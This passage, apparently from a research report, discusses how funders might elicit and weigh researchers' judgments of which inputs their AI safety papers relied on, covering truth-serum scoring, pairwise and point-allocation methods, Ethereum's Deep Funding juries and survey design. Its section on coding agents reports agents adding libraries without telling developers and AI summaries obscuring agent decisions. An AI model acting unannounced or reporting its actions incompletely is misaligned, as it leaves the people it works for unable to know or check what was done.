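| No | 60% | 75% | ln(0.60/0.75) = −0.22 | −0.28 |

The second term is −0.05 for everyone, because they all made the same prediction.

Honest answers can earn a higher score because people treat their own experience as evidence about others. A researcher who depended on the library will tend to expect "yes" to be more common than other respondents predict. Prelec showed that honest answers give the highest expected score if the other respondents are honest, the sample is large enough, and everyone starts from the same beliefs about the population and differs only in their own experience.

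Some evidence suggests that the method works on scientists. John, Loewenstein and Prelec used it in an anonymous survey of more than 2,000 psychologists for *Measuring the Prevalence of Questionable Research Practices With Incentives for Truth Telling* (2012). The incentive increased the number who admitted to questionable practices, especially the practices that respondents found hardest to defend. But a small bonus is unlikely to compensate a maintainer who might lose a grant by answering truthfully, whereas those psychologists gave up only the comfort of a flattering answer.

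A few false answers can also distort the scores in a small sample. Suppose only five of the 20 researchers had depended on the library, the 25% that everyone predicted. If three members of the library's team falsely say yes, the share rises to 40% and the scores are the same as in the table. The three earn 0.42 each for lying, while the 12 people who honestly say no lose points. Three false answers would hardly change the share among 1,000 respondents, but the whole field of technical AI safety has fewer people than that.

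Even when it works, a truth serum rewards people for saying what they believe, whether or not they are right. The developers in METR's 2025 trial mistakenly thought that AI had saved them time, and a truth serum would have encouraged them to say so.

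## Tests of comparing inputs and dividing credit among them

A researcher who calls six inputs essential may be right about all six, but a funder can't rank them from her answer. Asking her to compare the inputs, or to divide a limited amount of credit among them, makes her say which mattered more. Organisers have tried this with research documents, AI safety grants and software, and the answers they have published show how often respondents contradict each other and themselves.

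### Three formats

In a pairwise comparison, the respondent sees two inputs and says which mattered more. The organisers may also ask how many times more. With *n* inputs there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so six inputs make 15 pairs and 20 make 190. A respondent doesn't have to judge all 190, because 19 well-chosen comparisons can link all 20 inputs. But with only 19 answers, the organisers can't check any of them against the others.

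In a fixed-total allocation, the respondent divides a set number of points, usually 100. The researcher who wrote the invented paper about models that agree with users who are wrong gave 20 points to her open-weight model, 15 to her software library and 10 to the forum post that gave her the topic. By her points, the model mattered 1.33 times as much as the library, the library 1.5 times as much as the post, and the model twice as much as the post. These ratios are consistent (1.33 × 1.5 = 2), but they would be even if she had chosen the numbers at random, so a fixed-total allocation can't show that a respondent is contradicting herself.

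In a tree, the organisers first sort the inputs into groups. The respondent compares the inputs in each group with a reference input from that group, then compares the reference inputs with each other. For example, if her reference inputs are the model and a colleague's suggestion over lunch, she might say that the suggestion mattered twice as much as the model.

| Group | Input | Value within the group | Value after linking the groups | Share |
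|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools and data | Model (reference) | 1 | 1 | 20% |
| Tools and data | Dataset | 1 | 1 | 20% |
| Tools and data | Library | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10% |
| Ideas | Colleague's suggestion (reference) | 1 | 2 | 40% |
| Ideas | Forum post | 0.25 | 0.5 | 10% |

A tree needs few answers and mostly compares similar things. Its weak point is the answer that links the groups. If the author had said the suggestion mattered four times as much as the model, the share for ideas would have risen from 50% to 67%, and the post would have gained credit even though she had said nothing new about it.

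### Turning ratios into one scale

When people state ratios, their answers are rarely consistent. Suppose the author says that the model mattered 4 times as much as the library, and the library 6 times as much as the post. The model should then have mattered 24 times as much as the post, but she says 3 times when asked directly.

One way to reconcile these answers is to set the post's value at 1 and average over the chains of comparisons that lead to it. For the model, the direct comparison gives 3 and the chain through the library gives 24. Their geometric mean, which suits ratios, is √(3 × 24), or about 8.5. Nuño Sempere, who used this method in the two experiments below, counted only chains in which the value rises at every step or falls at every step. The library keeps its direct value of 6 because the route from the library up to the model and down to the post doesn't count.

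The other way is least squares on logarithms, which Moss (2022), in *Estimating value from pairwise comparisons*, recommends. If *d*<sub>ij</sub> is the stated ratio of input *i* to input *j*, the method looks for scores *β* that minimise

$$\sum_{(i,j)}\bigl(\beta_i-\beta_j-\ln d_{ij}\bigr)^2,$$

and each input's value is then *e*<sup>β</sup>. Logarithms turn ratios into differences, so that an answer twice as high as it should be counts as the same size of error as one half as high. For the three answers above, the best fit gives the model 6, the library 3 and the post 1. These values imply ratios of 2, 3 and 6 where the author said 4, 6 and 3, so the method has spread the contradiction evenly and treats each answer as wrong by a factor of two.

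| Input | Geometric means along chains | Least squares on logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 8.5 (55%) | 6 (60%) |
| Library | 6 (39%) | 3 (30%) |
| Post | 1 (6%) | 1 (10%) |

The two methods use the same answers from the author, but the shares they give the library differ by nine percentage points. The choice of method matters more when her answers contradict each other more.

Least squares can produce a scale whenever the comparisons connect all the inputs, even indirectly. In *Least squares for cardinal paired comparisons data*, Singh, Iliopoulos and Davidov (2024) show which patterns of comparisons guarantee that the estimates approach the true values as answers accumulate. The guarantee assumes that errors average out, so it does not cover a bias that most respondents share.

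### Six researchers and fifteen documents

In *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers* (Sempere, 2022), six researchers connected with effective altruism each spent one to two hours comparing 15 documents. The documents ranged from a comment on an online forum to Claude Shannon's *The Mathematical Theory of Communication*, which founded information theory. Using an app that showed two documents at a time, the researchers estimated how many times as valuable one was as the other. The app chose the pairs with a sorting method that prevented circular rankings, such as A above B, B above C and C above A.

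Nothing forced the ratios to be consistent with each other. Misha Yagudin rated one document twice as valuable as a second, the second 100 times as valuable as a third, and the third twice as valuable as a fourth. These ratings imply that the first was worth 400 times as much as the fourth, but when he compared the two directly, he said 33. Gavin Leech took particular care to be consistent and mostly succeeded, but one of his chains of comparisons implied a ratio of 50,000 where his direct answer was 10.

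Researchers also disagreed about how much documents can differ in value. Fin Moorhouse rated his top document about 126,000 times as valuable as his bottom one (5.1 orders of magnitude, or factors of ten). For Leech the ratio was about 4 trillion (12.6 orders of magnitude), and the average range was 7.6 orders of magnitude. Leech defended such numbers in the comments by comparing *Superintelligence*, a book on the risks of AI, with a short wiki entry. He argued that the book had 100,000 times as many readers, concerned a problem over 1,000 times as important and made 1,000 times as many new points, which multiplies to a factor of 100 billion.

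Ratios this large arise easily when the less valuable item is worth almost nothing, and they may not affect any decision. With 100 points to divide, Leech and Moorhouse would both have given the wiki entry zero. Still, the answers show that a coarse scale can hide large differences. Under the impact points in Open Philanthropy's survey, "helped a lot" could count for only ten times as much as "slightly helped".

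Linch Zhang rated one of his own forum posts as fairly valuable, but the other raters did not, and Yagudin considered it nearly worthless. However, Zhang rated another of his own pieces lower than most of the group did. Two posts by one author are far too few to show favouritism. The comparisons by Radicchi and colleagues are much better evidence of it.

Zhang doubted that the exercise could work at this speed. He said he had very little intuition for how much difference a piece of research had made unless he had thought about it deeply, because most of the effect depends on particular events, such as a funder changing a decision after reading a report. Participants were also unsure what "value" meant, so some of their disagreement may have come from interpreting the question differently. Sempere decided that in future he would specify whether he wanted the difference a work had made, its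 Shapley value or its total value.

Sempere had hoped to use the group's combined ratings as a standard for judging new research, but the results made him more sceptical. Moss reanalysed the same answers with least squares and was impressed by how well the researchers agreed. On a measure where 1 means perfect agreement, the six together scored 0.70, and pairs scored between 0.40 and 0.91. Both reactions are reasonable. Moss measured agreement on logarithms across a huge range, so the score depends heavily on researchers agreeing that Shannon's paper is near the top and a forum comment near the bottom. It changes little when they differ by a factor of ten over two similar documents, though a funder choosing between two similar libraries cares mostly about differences like that.

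Moss also estimated how far each person's answers differed from the single scale that fitted them best. For five of the six researchers, the typical gap was a factor of about 2.4 to 2.8. Leech's was about 9, but it fell to about 2.4 when Moss removed four unusual answers. Even with all six researchers' answers pooled, the 95% confidence interval for the value of Shannon's paper ran from 44 to 10,740 times that of the reference document, a paper on how measures fail once people use them as targets.

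Moss advises respondents not to try to be consistent. An answer worked out from earlier ones repeats their errors, whereas fresh judgments have separate errors that can partly cancel. On this view, a few contradictions are a sign that the answers contain independent information, and a respondent with none may have calculated some answers from others instead of thinking about the items.

### Nine grants and an hour's discussion

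In the second experiment, *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy's 2018 AI safety grants* (Sempere, 2022), six people who knew the field estimated the relative value of nine grants, including one to Oxford University for research on the global politics of AI. Looking back, they estimated how much difference each grant had made, which isn't the same as the value of the project it paid for, since another donor might have funded the project instead. Four of the six had also taken part in the first experiment.

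Participants first used the pairwise app, this time giving 90% intervals instead of single numbers. They then filled in a tree, comparing each grant with a reference grant of the same type and comparing the reference grants with one year of work by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. After seeing their results from both methods, they gave a best guess of each grant's value, and Sempere scaled the guesses to total 100. About a month later, the group discussed the grants for an hour and then divided roughly 100 units of value among them.

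Five people completed both the app and the tree, giving 45 pairs of intervals in which the same person had assessed the same grant twice. In 19 pairs, the intervals didn't overlap, which greatly surprised Sempere. If 90% intervals are well judged, each misses the true value 10% of the time, so one or both intervals in a pair should miss it at most 20% of the time. Two intervals that both contain the true value must overlap, so at most about 9 of the 45 pairs should have failed to overlap. Unless people understood the two questions differently, they were much too sure of their answers in at least one of the formats.

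After the discussion, the estimates mostly agreed. For example, all six intervals for the Oxford grant overlapped, though wide intervals overlap easily. One participant's interval ran from 0.1 to 1,000, and another's ran from −16 to 54, which includes the possibility that the grant did harm.

Sempere suggests that participants may have agreed because they learned the same facts from each other or because they gave in to social pressure. Shared information is a plausible explanation because no one knew everything about all nine grants, and a single fact, such as what a grantee went on to do, could reasonably change everyone's estimate. Deferring to the person who knows most about a grant could also improve the group's answers, but participants may instead have deferred to whoever was most confident or respected. After the first experiment, Leech had suggested discussing the largest disagreements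 but warned that people differ in how persuasive they are and how readily they give way.

One participant missed the discussion and only read the notes, but that person's interval for the Oxford grant also overlapped with the others. This is slight evidence for shared knowledge, since a reader feels less pressure to agree than someone in the room, though the participant could have picked up opinions as well as facts from the notes.

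The experiment also can't show that the discussion caused the agreement. Between the first and last estimates, participants had seen their own contradictions, had a month to reflect and switched from ratios to dividing units, which some found less painful. They had also accidentally reported averages before the discussion and medians after it, and those can differ greatly when someone is very uncertain. Sempere calls the convergence a weak positive sign of accuracy, which seems about right. He suggests having a separate group make independent estimates. If that group reached different answers after its own discussion, the first group's agreement would look more like a result of who took part.

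For important decisions, Sempere recommends listing the steps by which a grant could have had its effect and estimating each one. His two quick estimates of this kind for the Oxford group differed by a factor of about six, but anyone who disagrees can at least identify which step they dispute.

Participants in both experiments judged overall value, not what any result depended on. The invented paper could not have existed without an open-weight model, whether or not it was useful to anyone. An author may find dependence easier to judge, because she knows her own project and can ignore its effect on the world. But it may be just as hard, since she too has to imagine a project that never happened.

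### Jurors for Ethereum's software

Deep Funding, which began in late 2024, uses a question much closer to one about research inputs. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed it as a way to pay for the free software that Ethereum relies on. According to *Deep Funding (AI-PGF)* (2026) by Gitcoin, which runs funding rounds for open-source software, Deep Funding replaces the question of how much a project has contributed to humanity with that of how much credit for a given outcome belongs to a given dependency.

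*Deep Funding*, by Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta, describes a tree of weights that divides the credit for Ethereum among main projects, in shares that add up to 1. An "originality score" sets how much of its share each project keeps for its own work, and the project's dependencies divide the rest. A web browser that mostly reuses another browser's code might score 0.2, and a programming language written largely from scratch might score 0.8. A project with a tenth of a $350,000 fund and an originality score of 0.8 would keep $28,000, and its dependencies would share $7,000.

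No jury could judge thousands of dependencies, so in Deep Funding, jurors judge a sample of pairs, and contestants submit computer models that predict the weights for all the dependencies. The organisers reward the models that come closest to the jurors' answers. They later added a prediction market, in which traders bet on what the jurors will decide.

In the pilot, which ran until 2025, about 45 jurors made roughly 650 comparisons over nine months. They saw two projects, chose the one more valuable to Ethereum and said how many times more valuable it was. When two jurors saw the same pair of main projects, they chose the same winner 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. That figure comes from only 60 pairs, so the true rate could be between about 51% and 75%. For general-purpose dependencies, which were a more varied group, jurors agreed 89% of the time. Jurors could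 evidently tell a vital library from a minor convenience, but they could not reliably tell which of two important projects was more valuable.

Gasquez, in *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*, analysed 407 of the comparisons and found no juror who had ranked projects in a circle (A above B, B above C, and C above A). This is weak evidence of consistency, because most jurors had almost no opportunity to contradict themselves in this way. The median juror made 12 comparisons among 45 projects, and if the pairs were random, there was only about a 2% chance that these included all three pairs from even one group of three projects. Some of the ratios that Gasquez could check did conflict. He also found that 252 of the 321 different pairs had each been judged by only one juror.

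*Lessons from Building Verdict* (Niemerg, 2026) reports that jurors disagreed about the winner 40% of the time. The median ratio they stated was 5, but the median ratio on the scale that best fitted all the answers was 1.8. Niemerg, who built a new app for the jurors, concludes that they exaggerated differences about threefold.

Disagreement could explain most of this gap even if no juror exaggerated. If two jurors agree 60% of the time, about 72% of jurors favour the same project in a typical pair (0.72² + 0.28² ≈ 0.60). Suppose every juror says the ratio is 5, but 28% of them name the other project as the winner. Averaging the logarithms then gives a ratio of 5<sup>0.72−0.28</sup>, or about 2. The jurors might all have meant the ratios they stated and valued different things, in which case reducing those ratios would be the wrong correction.

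A few extreme answers had a large effect. Gasquez found that removing one juror's 17 comparisons changed the projects' weights by an average of 34%, while removing the next most influential juror's 23 comparisons changed them by about 5%. Niemerg describes a juror who rated the programming language Solidity 999 times as valuable as Remix, a program for writing code in it. Combined with the other answers, that rating gave Solidity about a quarter of all the funding, which the juror had no way to foresee.

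The division of credit also depended on the fitting formula. duemelin, also in *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*, used least squares on 374 comparisons and gave 17% of the credit to the collection of documents that set out proposed changes to Ethereum. In *Deep Funding*, his notes on the project, Gasquez writes that the same collection got 30% in the pilot under a formula that gives less weight to outlying answers, and that jurors didn't find this share reasonable. The two calculations may have used somewhat different data, but a funder who announced only one figure would have given a false impression of precision.

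### What the models and markets added

Contestants submitted 30 models in 2025, and the organisers used the winner's predictions to divide money among the 45 projects. Gasquez's entry used 612 comparisons made by nine AI language models and no juror data. It led the public leaderboard for most of the contest, and adding the jurors' comparisons didn't improve its score. The language models' comparisons may reflect an understanding of the software, but they may also reflect its reputation, which the jurors knew too. Outsiders in Nisbett and Bellows's experiment could similarly predict people's explanations without seeing the file those people had read.

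Other models did worse on judgments they hadn't seen. One contestant's neural network reached the top ten on the provisional leaderboard but earned no points on the final one. Traders staked more than $10,000 in the prediction market. *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round* reports that, of the ten model builders whose trading the organisers subsidised, five made a profit and three a small loss. A profit shows only that a trader predicted the jury's judgments, though the organisers considered this result good news.

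The 2026 round has $350,000 to divide among 98 projects and their dependencies. Niemerg's app gives jurors AI-written project summaries, which they liked, and an AI's suggested answer to each comparison. Only about 20 people completed the whole process. The 98 projects make 4,753 pairs, and the organisers had about 200 comparisons of main projects when they published a status update, which covers at most 4% of the pairs. *The Pairwise Paradigm* (2025) names the difficulty of collecting enough answers as the method's main weakness, even though each question is simple.

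Niemerg stopped asking people to compare pairs of dependencies. The lists had been full of irrelevant packages, and maintainers found it absurd to compare a critical library with a tool for formatting code. In the new version, an AI system reads the project's code, removes dependencies that the project doesn't really use and proposes a weight for each of the others. The weight depends on, among other things, how hard the dependency would be to replace and how much extra work the project would have needed without it. The maintainer sees all the weights in one table and corrects the ones that look wrong, typically four to seven.

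Editing a table is a fixed-total allocation with the weights already filled in. It is much less work than starting from an empty table, and several maintainers said the AI had correctly identified the three to five most important dependencies, though they had already seen its list. A maintainer who changes five numbers out of 70 may agree with the other 65 or may not have thought about them. To tell the difference, the organisers could give some maintainers an empty table or one with deliberately altered weights.

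Nearly all the data on dependencies came from sessions in which an organiser sat with a maintainer or talked them through the app on a call. Niemerg considers these the best data, and someone who has to explain an answer may well think harder about it. But an organiser's presence can also influence the answer, as in the discussion of the nine grants. To get more jurors, Niemerg recommends paying a project only if someone connected with it completes the evaluation. This would recruit the people who know the software best, but each would have a financial stake in the result.

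The organisers don't appear to have published final payouts for this round by early December 2026.

Even when jurors compared whole projects, their answers didn't seem to measure how much other projects depended on each one. In *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, a contestant called i-anasop scored the 98 projects by how central they were in the dependency network and compared these scores with the jury's weights. The correlation was −0.13, which is too weak to distinguish from zero with 98 projects. A cryptography library that 26 other projects depend on received only a moderate weight, while the highest weights went to programs and specifications that other projects don't build on. The jurors' answers may still have been reasonable, since they had to say which project was more valuable to Ethereum. But a funder who asks alignment researchers which inputs were most "valuable" may also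 hear about famous results instead of the code those results depend on.

### Why consistent answers can still be wrong

Agreement between participants was highest when the six people in Sempere's second experiment divided 100 units after a discussion. Fixed-total allocation therefore has the best record of the three formats, but the comparison is unfair because participants used the other two before they had talked to each other. Asking only which of two inputs mattered more seems to give steadier answers than asking for a ratio, at least when the inputs are very different. None of these organisers randomly assigned people to formats, so nobody knows how much of the agreement was due to the format.

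Contradictions show that something is wrong. One document can't be worth both 400 times and 33 times as much as another, so at least one of Yagudin's answers must be in error. But a lack of contradictions doesn't show that the answers are right. If the invented paper's author has forgotten that the forum post gave her the topic, she will give the post no points, rate it below every other input in a pairwise comparison and put it at the bottom of its group in a tree. Her answers will be wrong in all three formats without contradicting one another.

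Agreement between people has the same limitation when they share a belief. In METR's 2025 trial, economists and machine-learning experts predicted almost identical time savings from AI tools, but the developers were slower with them. A prediction market doesn't remove a shared error either. Yeung and colleagues acknowledge that a perfectly informed trader would push a project's price to its true value plus the jurors' bias, because the jurors' verdict determines the payout. They hope to prevent this by keeping jurors' identities secret until trading ends, but traders could still profit from any bias they expect most jurors to have, such as a preference for well-known projects.

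Gasquez (2025), in *Weight Allocation Mechanism Evals*, points out that such weights have no known correct answer to compare them with. Organisers could create a few known answers for research inputs. They could randomly assign researchers one of two libraries for the same task and time them, much as METR's 2026 pilot randomly assigned participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5. They could then ask other users how much time the better library saves. If the pairwise answers came closer to the measured saving than the divided points did, that would be a reason to prefer pairwise questions, even if their answers contradicted each other more often.

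## Designing a survey to reduce these distortions

Organisers can reduce the effects of forgetting and of respondents' stake in the answers more by choosing whom to ask, when to ask them, and which records to show them than by changing the question format. Most of the evidence for these choices comes from surveys on other topics, such as jobs and house moves, so a funder would be among the first to try many of them in a survey about alignment research.

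### Drawing papers before choosing people

Organisers who rely on advisers to recommend respondents, as Open Philanthropy did in 2020, mostly reach people the advisers know. They can avoid this by drawing finished papers at random and writing to an author of each. Nagaoka, Igami and colleagues (2011) did this in Japan and the United States for *Knowledge Creation Process in Science*. In each country they drew about 3,000 papers from the most-cited 1% and 7,000 from the rest, then looked for the corresponding authors. About 4,400 scientists each answered questions about the project behind one paper. In both countries, scientific literature was by far the most important source of ideas for the projects, ahead of colleagues at the same institution.

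Prolific authors can still dominate a random sample of papers. If one person wrote 20 of the 400 papers on a list, a sample of 40 will contain two of that person's papers on average. Nagaoka and colleagues asked each person about only one paper, which limits that person's influence but gives each of their papers a smaller chance of selection. It seems better to keep every paper drawn and, when two share an author, send the second to a different co-author.

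The questionnaire also has to define "project". Japanese respondents reported about three times as much labour and three times as many papers per project as Americans, and Nagaoka and colleagues suspect that the Americans understood the word more narrowly. A survey of inputs could define a project as everything from the first idea for the sampled paper to its release, including failed experiments.

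Random sampling also needs a list to sample from. One candidate is the 2025 Shallow Review, a catalogue of technical AI safety research with about 800 links. According to *Methodology*, its compilers searched for key terms, read forum posts and collected all the papers of about 120 safety researchers. The last step probably overrepresents those researchers. The compilers also used only public information and admit that they mostly missed early-stage work that is hard to write up.

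Sampling from conference proceedings would be more systematic but would leave out more theory. By one count, three leading machine-learning conferences accepted 2,328 AI safety papers between 2019 and mid-2026. Only 27 were about agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how goal-directed systems behave. A random sample of 40 papers would probably include none of them. Experimental researchers could still credit theory, but the survey would not ask theorists what they had relied on. A funder that cares about both experiments and theory should draw a fixed number of papers from each.

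### Asking soon after the paper appears

Nagaoka and colleagues asked researchers about the projects behind papers they had submitted five to ten years earlier. Only 11–17% of respondents, depending on the country and how highly cited the paper was, said that both the main result and the process had matched their expectations. An author who has forgotten the details therefore usually can't reconstruct them from the original plan or the grant application.

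Organisers could instead write to authors within a few weeks of a paper's release. The authors won't know yet whether the result will hold up or influence anyone, but they can still say what the work depended on. If the project took eighteen months, they will still have to recall its early stages from more than a year before.

### Memory first, then a list

The unprompted question has to come first, because respondents can't forget a list of inputs once they have seen it. The form should also lock their answers before it shows the list, so that nobody can go back and add inputs from it. Organisers can then report which inputs people named from memory and which they credited only after a reminder.

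The list of inputs should come from the paper's own records and appear in a different random order for each respondent. References alone are not enough, because they can leave out software or understate its role. *The Reciprocal Impact of Science and Software* (2026) concludes that citations undercount software severely and unevenly. It cites a finding that only 22.3% of formal software citations point to the software itself, while 69.6% point to an article about it.

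A researcher's code is a better record of the software they used. *Best practices in software citation* (2026) recommends citing the main packages a researcher used directly, plus any underlying package that played a distinctive role, and leaving the rest to a file that lists everything the code needs to run. Because that file can be very long, organisers could start with the packages the code loads by name, and add an underlying package only if the funder wants to know about it.

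For the list of inputs, the organisers can take the names of people who helped from a paper's acknowledgements, and datasets, theory and forum posts from its references and links. To keep the list to about a dozen items, they could include every input they want to compare across papers and a random selection of the others, followed by blank rows. They could also add one plausible tool that the project never used. If many authors credit it, the list is leading them to agree rather than helping them remember.

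### Calendars and landmark events

An event history calendar is a sheet or screen with a time axis and a row for each part of someone's life, such as homes, jobs and illnesses. Interviewers often begin with landmark events that are easy to date, then use them as cues. Remembering one job helps people remember the next, and a house move may remind them that they changed jobs at the same time.

*The Integration of a Computer Assisted Interviewing Event History Calendar* (Belli, 2005) describes a 1998 experiment with members of a long-running American household survey. Interviewers telephoned them to ask about events in 1996 and 1997. The researchers randomly assigned 309 people to a calendar interview and 307 to an ordinary list of questions, then compared the answers about 1996 with what the same people had reported a year earlier.

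| What people reported | Ordinary questions: earlier report → 1998 | Calendar: earlier report → 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Moved house | 18.6% → 12.4% | 20.5% → 18.9% |
| Held two or more jobs | 24.4% → 15.0% | Almost unchanged |

The calendar gave better answers in 12 of 23 comparisons, and the ordinary questions gave better answers in one. The two kinds of interview took about the same time. The delay of one to two years is close to what a survey of research projects would involve. However, the earlier reports were also answers from memory, not official records.

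The calendar also introduced some errors. The original article, *Event history calendars and question list surveys*, reports that people overstated their number of jobs significantly more often with the calendar. The overall job figures were probably accurate partly because extra jobs offset forgotten ones. Errors that cancel out barely affect an average over many papers, but they matter if a funder wants to know what a particular paper relied on.

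Calendars don't improve recall of every kind of event. In *Reducing underreports of behaviors in retrospective surveys*, Lugtig, Glasner and Boeve (2016) asked people about a year's visits to their family doctor. A timeline with landmarks did not significantly improve reporting, and the estimate was still lower than one based on register data. Visits to the doctor are brief and scattered, unlike jobs and homes, which last for months and follow one another. A calendar may therefore help researchers recall their phases of work, which are more like jobs, better than helpful conversations, which are more like visits to the doctor.

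An interviewer could mark dates from a researcher's records on the calendar. In the invented paper, the researcher's saved code would show when her month of looking in the wrong place ended. If the interviewer marks that date and asks what made her change direction, she is more likely to mention the lunch than if asked "Did any conversations help you?" Other landmarks could be a conference deadline, the release of a new model or the first experiment that worked. The calendar also needs rows for reading and for conversations, or the answers will be biased towards whatever left traces in the code.

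Asking people to fill in a calendar on their own is cheaper but less reliable. In a Canadian health study, *Use of a self-completed life history calendar*, only 48% of 2,727 participants prepared the calendar they had received. Participants who prepared it left 22% fewer answers missing, but only 0.7% of answers were missing overall. People who prepare a calendar may also be more careful in general, though the researchers tried to adjust for such differences.

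### When an AI agent chose the library

All these methods assume that the author once knew what she had used. AI coding agents, which plan, write and run code with little supervision, make this less certain. *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (Lulla et al., 2026) points out that an agent can add a library without mentioning it, and that the developer may not notice until someone audits the code. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026) distinguishes people who read a project's documentation from people who use the project through an AI assistant. The second group has much less reason to remember the project's name.

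How often this happens in research isn't clear. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 code changes proposed by agents. The agents loaded at least one library in 29.5% of the changes but added a library new to the project in only 1.3%. This suggests that agents mostly use libraries the project already has. But a few changes that set up new projects added many libraries at once, and research code often begins as a new project. The data also end in August 2025, and agents have improved since.

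Suppose an AI agent chose the library in the invented paper and the author never noticed. She could honestly say that she hadn't used it. The prompted list would correct this, since the library's name is in her code, but she would have little to say about its importance. The form should therefore let her answer "I chose it", "an AI agent chose it and I knew" or "I didn't know it was there".

The replacement question changes too. She estimated that writing her own code would have taken three weeks. An agent might have written it in a day or switched to a competing library within minutes, so she should be asked what she would have done with the AI tools she had. Her answer could make the library look much less valuable than it was a few years ago, and that lower value might be correct. But the agent may be able to write a substitute only because it was trained on the library's code, and that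 contribution would not appear in the author's answers or the project's records.

Coding agents' recommendations can also change which libraries appear in a survey. Lulla and colleagues cite a study in which one database tool completely replaced another in Claude Code's recommendations after a version change. If something similar happened to interpretability libraries, a funder could mistake a new AI model's recommendations for researchers' own judgment.

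Session logs can show whether the user or the agent chose a library. The logs collected in *SWE-chat* (2026) contain the user's requests, the agent's replies and the commands it ran. An install command shows when the library was added, and the preceding request shows whether the user asked for it. But few projects keep complete logs. *Between the Commits* (2026) reports that the median project in that collection had eight recorded sessions, and 17.6% had one.

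Organisers should search the logs directly rather than rely on an AI summary. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) found that AI-written summaries shortened or obscured the agent's decisions. Logs can also contain unpublished ideas, so authors may be more willing to run a small program on their own computers that extracts only each library's name and the date it was added.

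### Checking answers against documents

Records are good evidence of use and timing but weak evidence of importance. The table shows what they could add for the invented paper.

| What the author says | What could confirm it | What she alone can explain |
|---|---|---|
| "I used the library every week" | The code and its saved versions | How she would have managed without it |
| "The post gave me the topic" | Notes or messages from before the project | Whether she would have found the topic anyway |
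| "The lunch ended a month of searching" | A change in the experiments that week | Whether she was about to change direction |

If an answer and a record disagree, the organisers should ask the author about it and keep both versions. For example, a library missing from the code may have been essential to an early experiment that she later deleted.

Independent readers can also judge which references mattered. *PST-Bench* (2024) defines a paper's sources as the references that directly inspired its main idea or supplied its basic method. Two readers with no stake in the inputs could apply this definition to every sampled paper. They could be wrong, since they never saw the project, but a large disagreement with an author would be worth a follow-up question.

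Language models can read far more papers than people can. In an early test, *OAG-Bench* (2024) found that a small model trained on scientific text beat GPT-4 and other general models at picking out a paper's key sources. The general models in that test are long out of date, and analysts now use newer ones for much harder judgments.

### A language model's verdict on 521 contributions

A 2026 analysis examined whether AI safety research depends on frontier models, the most capable ones available at the time. Its author collected 521 papers and posts from the 2023, 2024 and 2025 editions of the Shallow Review. The language model GPT-5.6-sol then assessed each one using its text, its date, the models used in the work and information about the best model of the period. It scored 477 and found too little evidence to score the other 44.

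| Score | Meaning | Contributions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The result didn't depend on experiments with AI models | 59 (12.4%) |
| 2 | Smaller, older or specialised models were enough | 248 (52.0%) |
| 3 | More capable models strengthened the work, but weaker ones also showed the main finding | 157 (32.9%) |
| 4 | The main result needed a frontier model | 13 (2.7%) |

Scores differed widely between fields. All 43 contributions on theory and agent foundations scored 1 or 2, as did 86.5% of those on interpretability, while 62.5% of those on evaluations and benchmarks scored 3. Of the quarter of papers with the most citations per year, 7.3% needed a frontier model. The author concluded that better models often help safety research but are rarely necessary for it.

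The scores need checking. The author scored ten papers by hand and agreed with the model on five. With so few papers, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 19% to 81%. All five disagreements were between 2 and 3, and the model gave the higher score in four of them. When the author rewrote the instructions to favor lower or higher scores and tested them on 100 papers, the share scoring 3 ranged from 30% to 40% and the share scoring 4 from 0% to 5%. The share scoring 4 therefore stayed low when the wording changed, but the share scoring 3 is uncertain.

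A more serious problem is that a paper could score 4 only if it contained evidence that a weaker model would not have been enough. Authors often have no reason to publish such evidence. For example, the researcher who told Bucknall and Trager about returning to an idea with a better model might not have mentioned the first attempt in a paper about the second. So 4s may be rare partly because authors leave this evidence out.

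The frontier also moves. One 2024 paper scored 2 because it used Llama 2 and older models. The work didn't require the best model of 2024, but it used one that had existed for only about a year and couldn't have been done without it. A low score therefore shows that researchers could work behind the frontier, but not that they could have done the same work if AI progress had stopped several years earlier.

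Authors could correct several of these errors because they know whether they tried a weaker model first, what they would have done without the stronger one, and whether an AI system wrote code or suggested ideas that the paper doesn't mention. Even a few corrections could change the main result. If authors checked a random 60 of the 464 contributions that scored below 4 and found that three (5%) had needed a frontier model, that would imply about 23 missed cases, more than the 13 the model found.

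The organisers should collect the authors' answers before showing them the model's score. They could then show a random half of the authors the score and the reasons for it, and ask everyone to reconsider their answers. If the authors who saw the score changed their answers towards it much more than the others did, their later agreement would be weak evidence that the model was right.

### Forty papers and three inputs

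This invented survey shows how much the design can change a ranking. The organisers draw 40 papers and ask about a software library, a dataset and a theoretical post. One author replies for each of 30 papers, and three authors reply for each of the other ten, which have larger teams, making 60 respondents. For simplicity, co-authors always give the same answers and have the same stakes.

| Method of counting | Library | Dataset | Post |
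|---|---|---|---|
| Unprompted mentions | 24 of 60 (40%) | 15 of 60 (25%) | 6 of 60 (10%) |
| Prompted answers added | 30 of 60 (50%) | 24 of 60 (40%) | 18 of 60 (30%) |
| Ratings with a stake removed | 16 of 46 (35%) | 22 of 58 (38%) | 17 of 59 (29%) |
| Each paper counted once | 10 of 34 (29%) | 16 of 38 (42%) | 13 of 39 (33%) |

Adding the prompted answers triples the post's score, because many authors had read it early and forgotten it. The library's score rises by the smallest proportion, since people who use it every week hardly need a reminder.

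The library then loses the most credit when the organisers exclude ratings by people with a stake. After prompting, respondents from 16 papers credited it, with one respondent from each of nine papers and three from each of the other seven. The respondents from two of the nine and four of the seven had helped to write the library or worked for its maintainer. Excluding them removes 2 + 4 × 3 = 14 people, leaving 16 who credit the library out of 46.

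Counting each paper once moves the library from second place to last, because large teams liked it and each had been counted three times. If the organisers average the answers within each paper, those 16 respondents count as ten papers out of 34.

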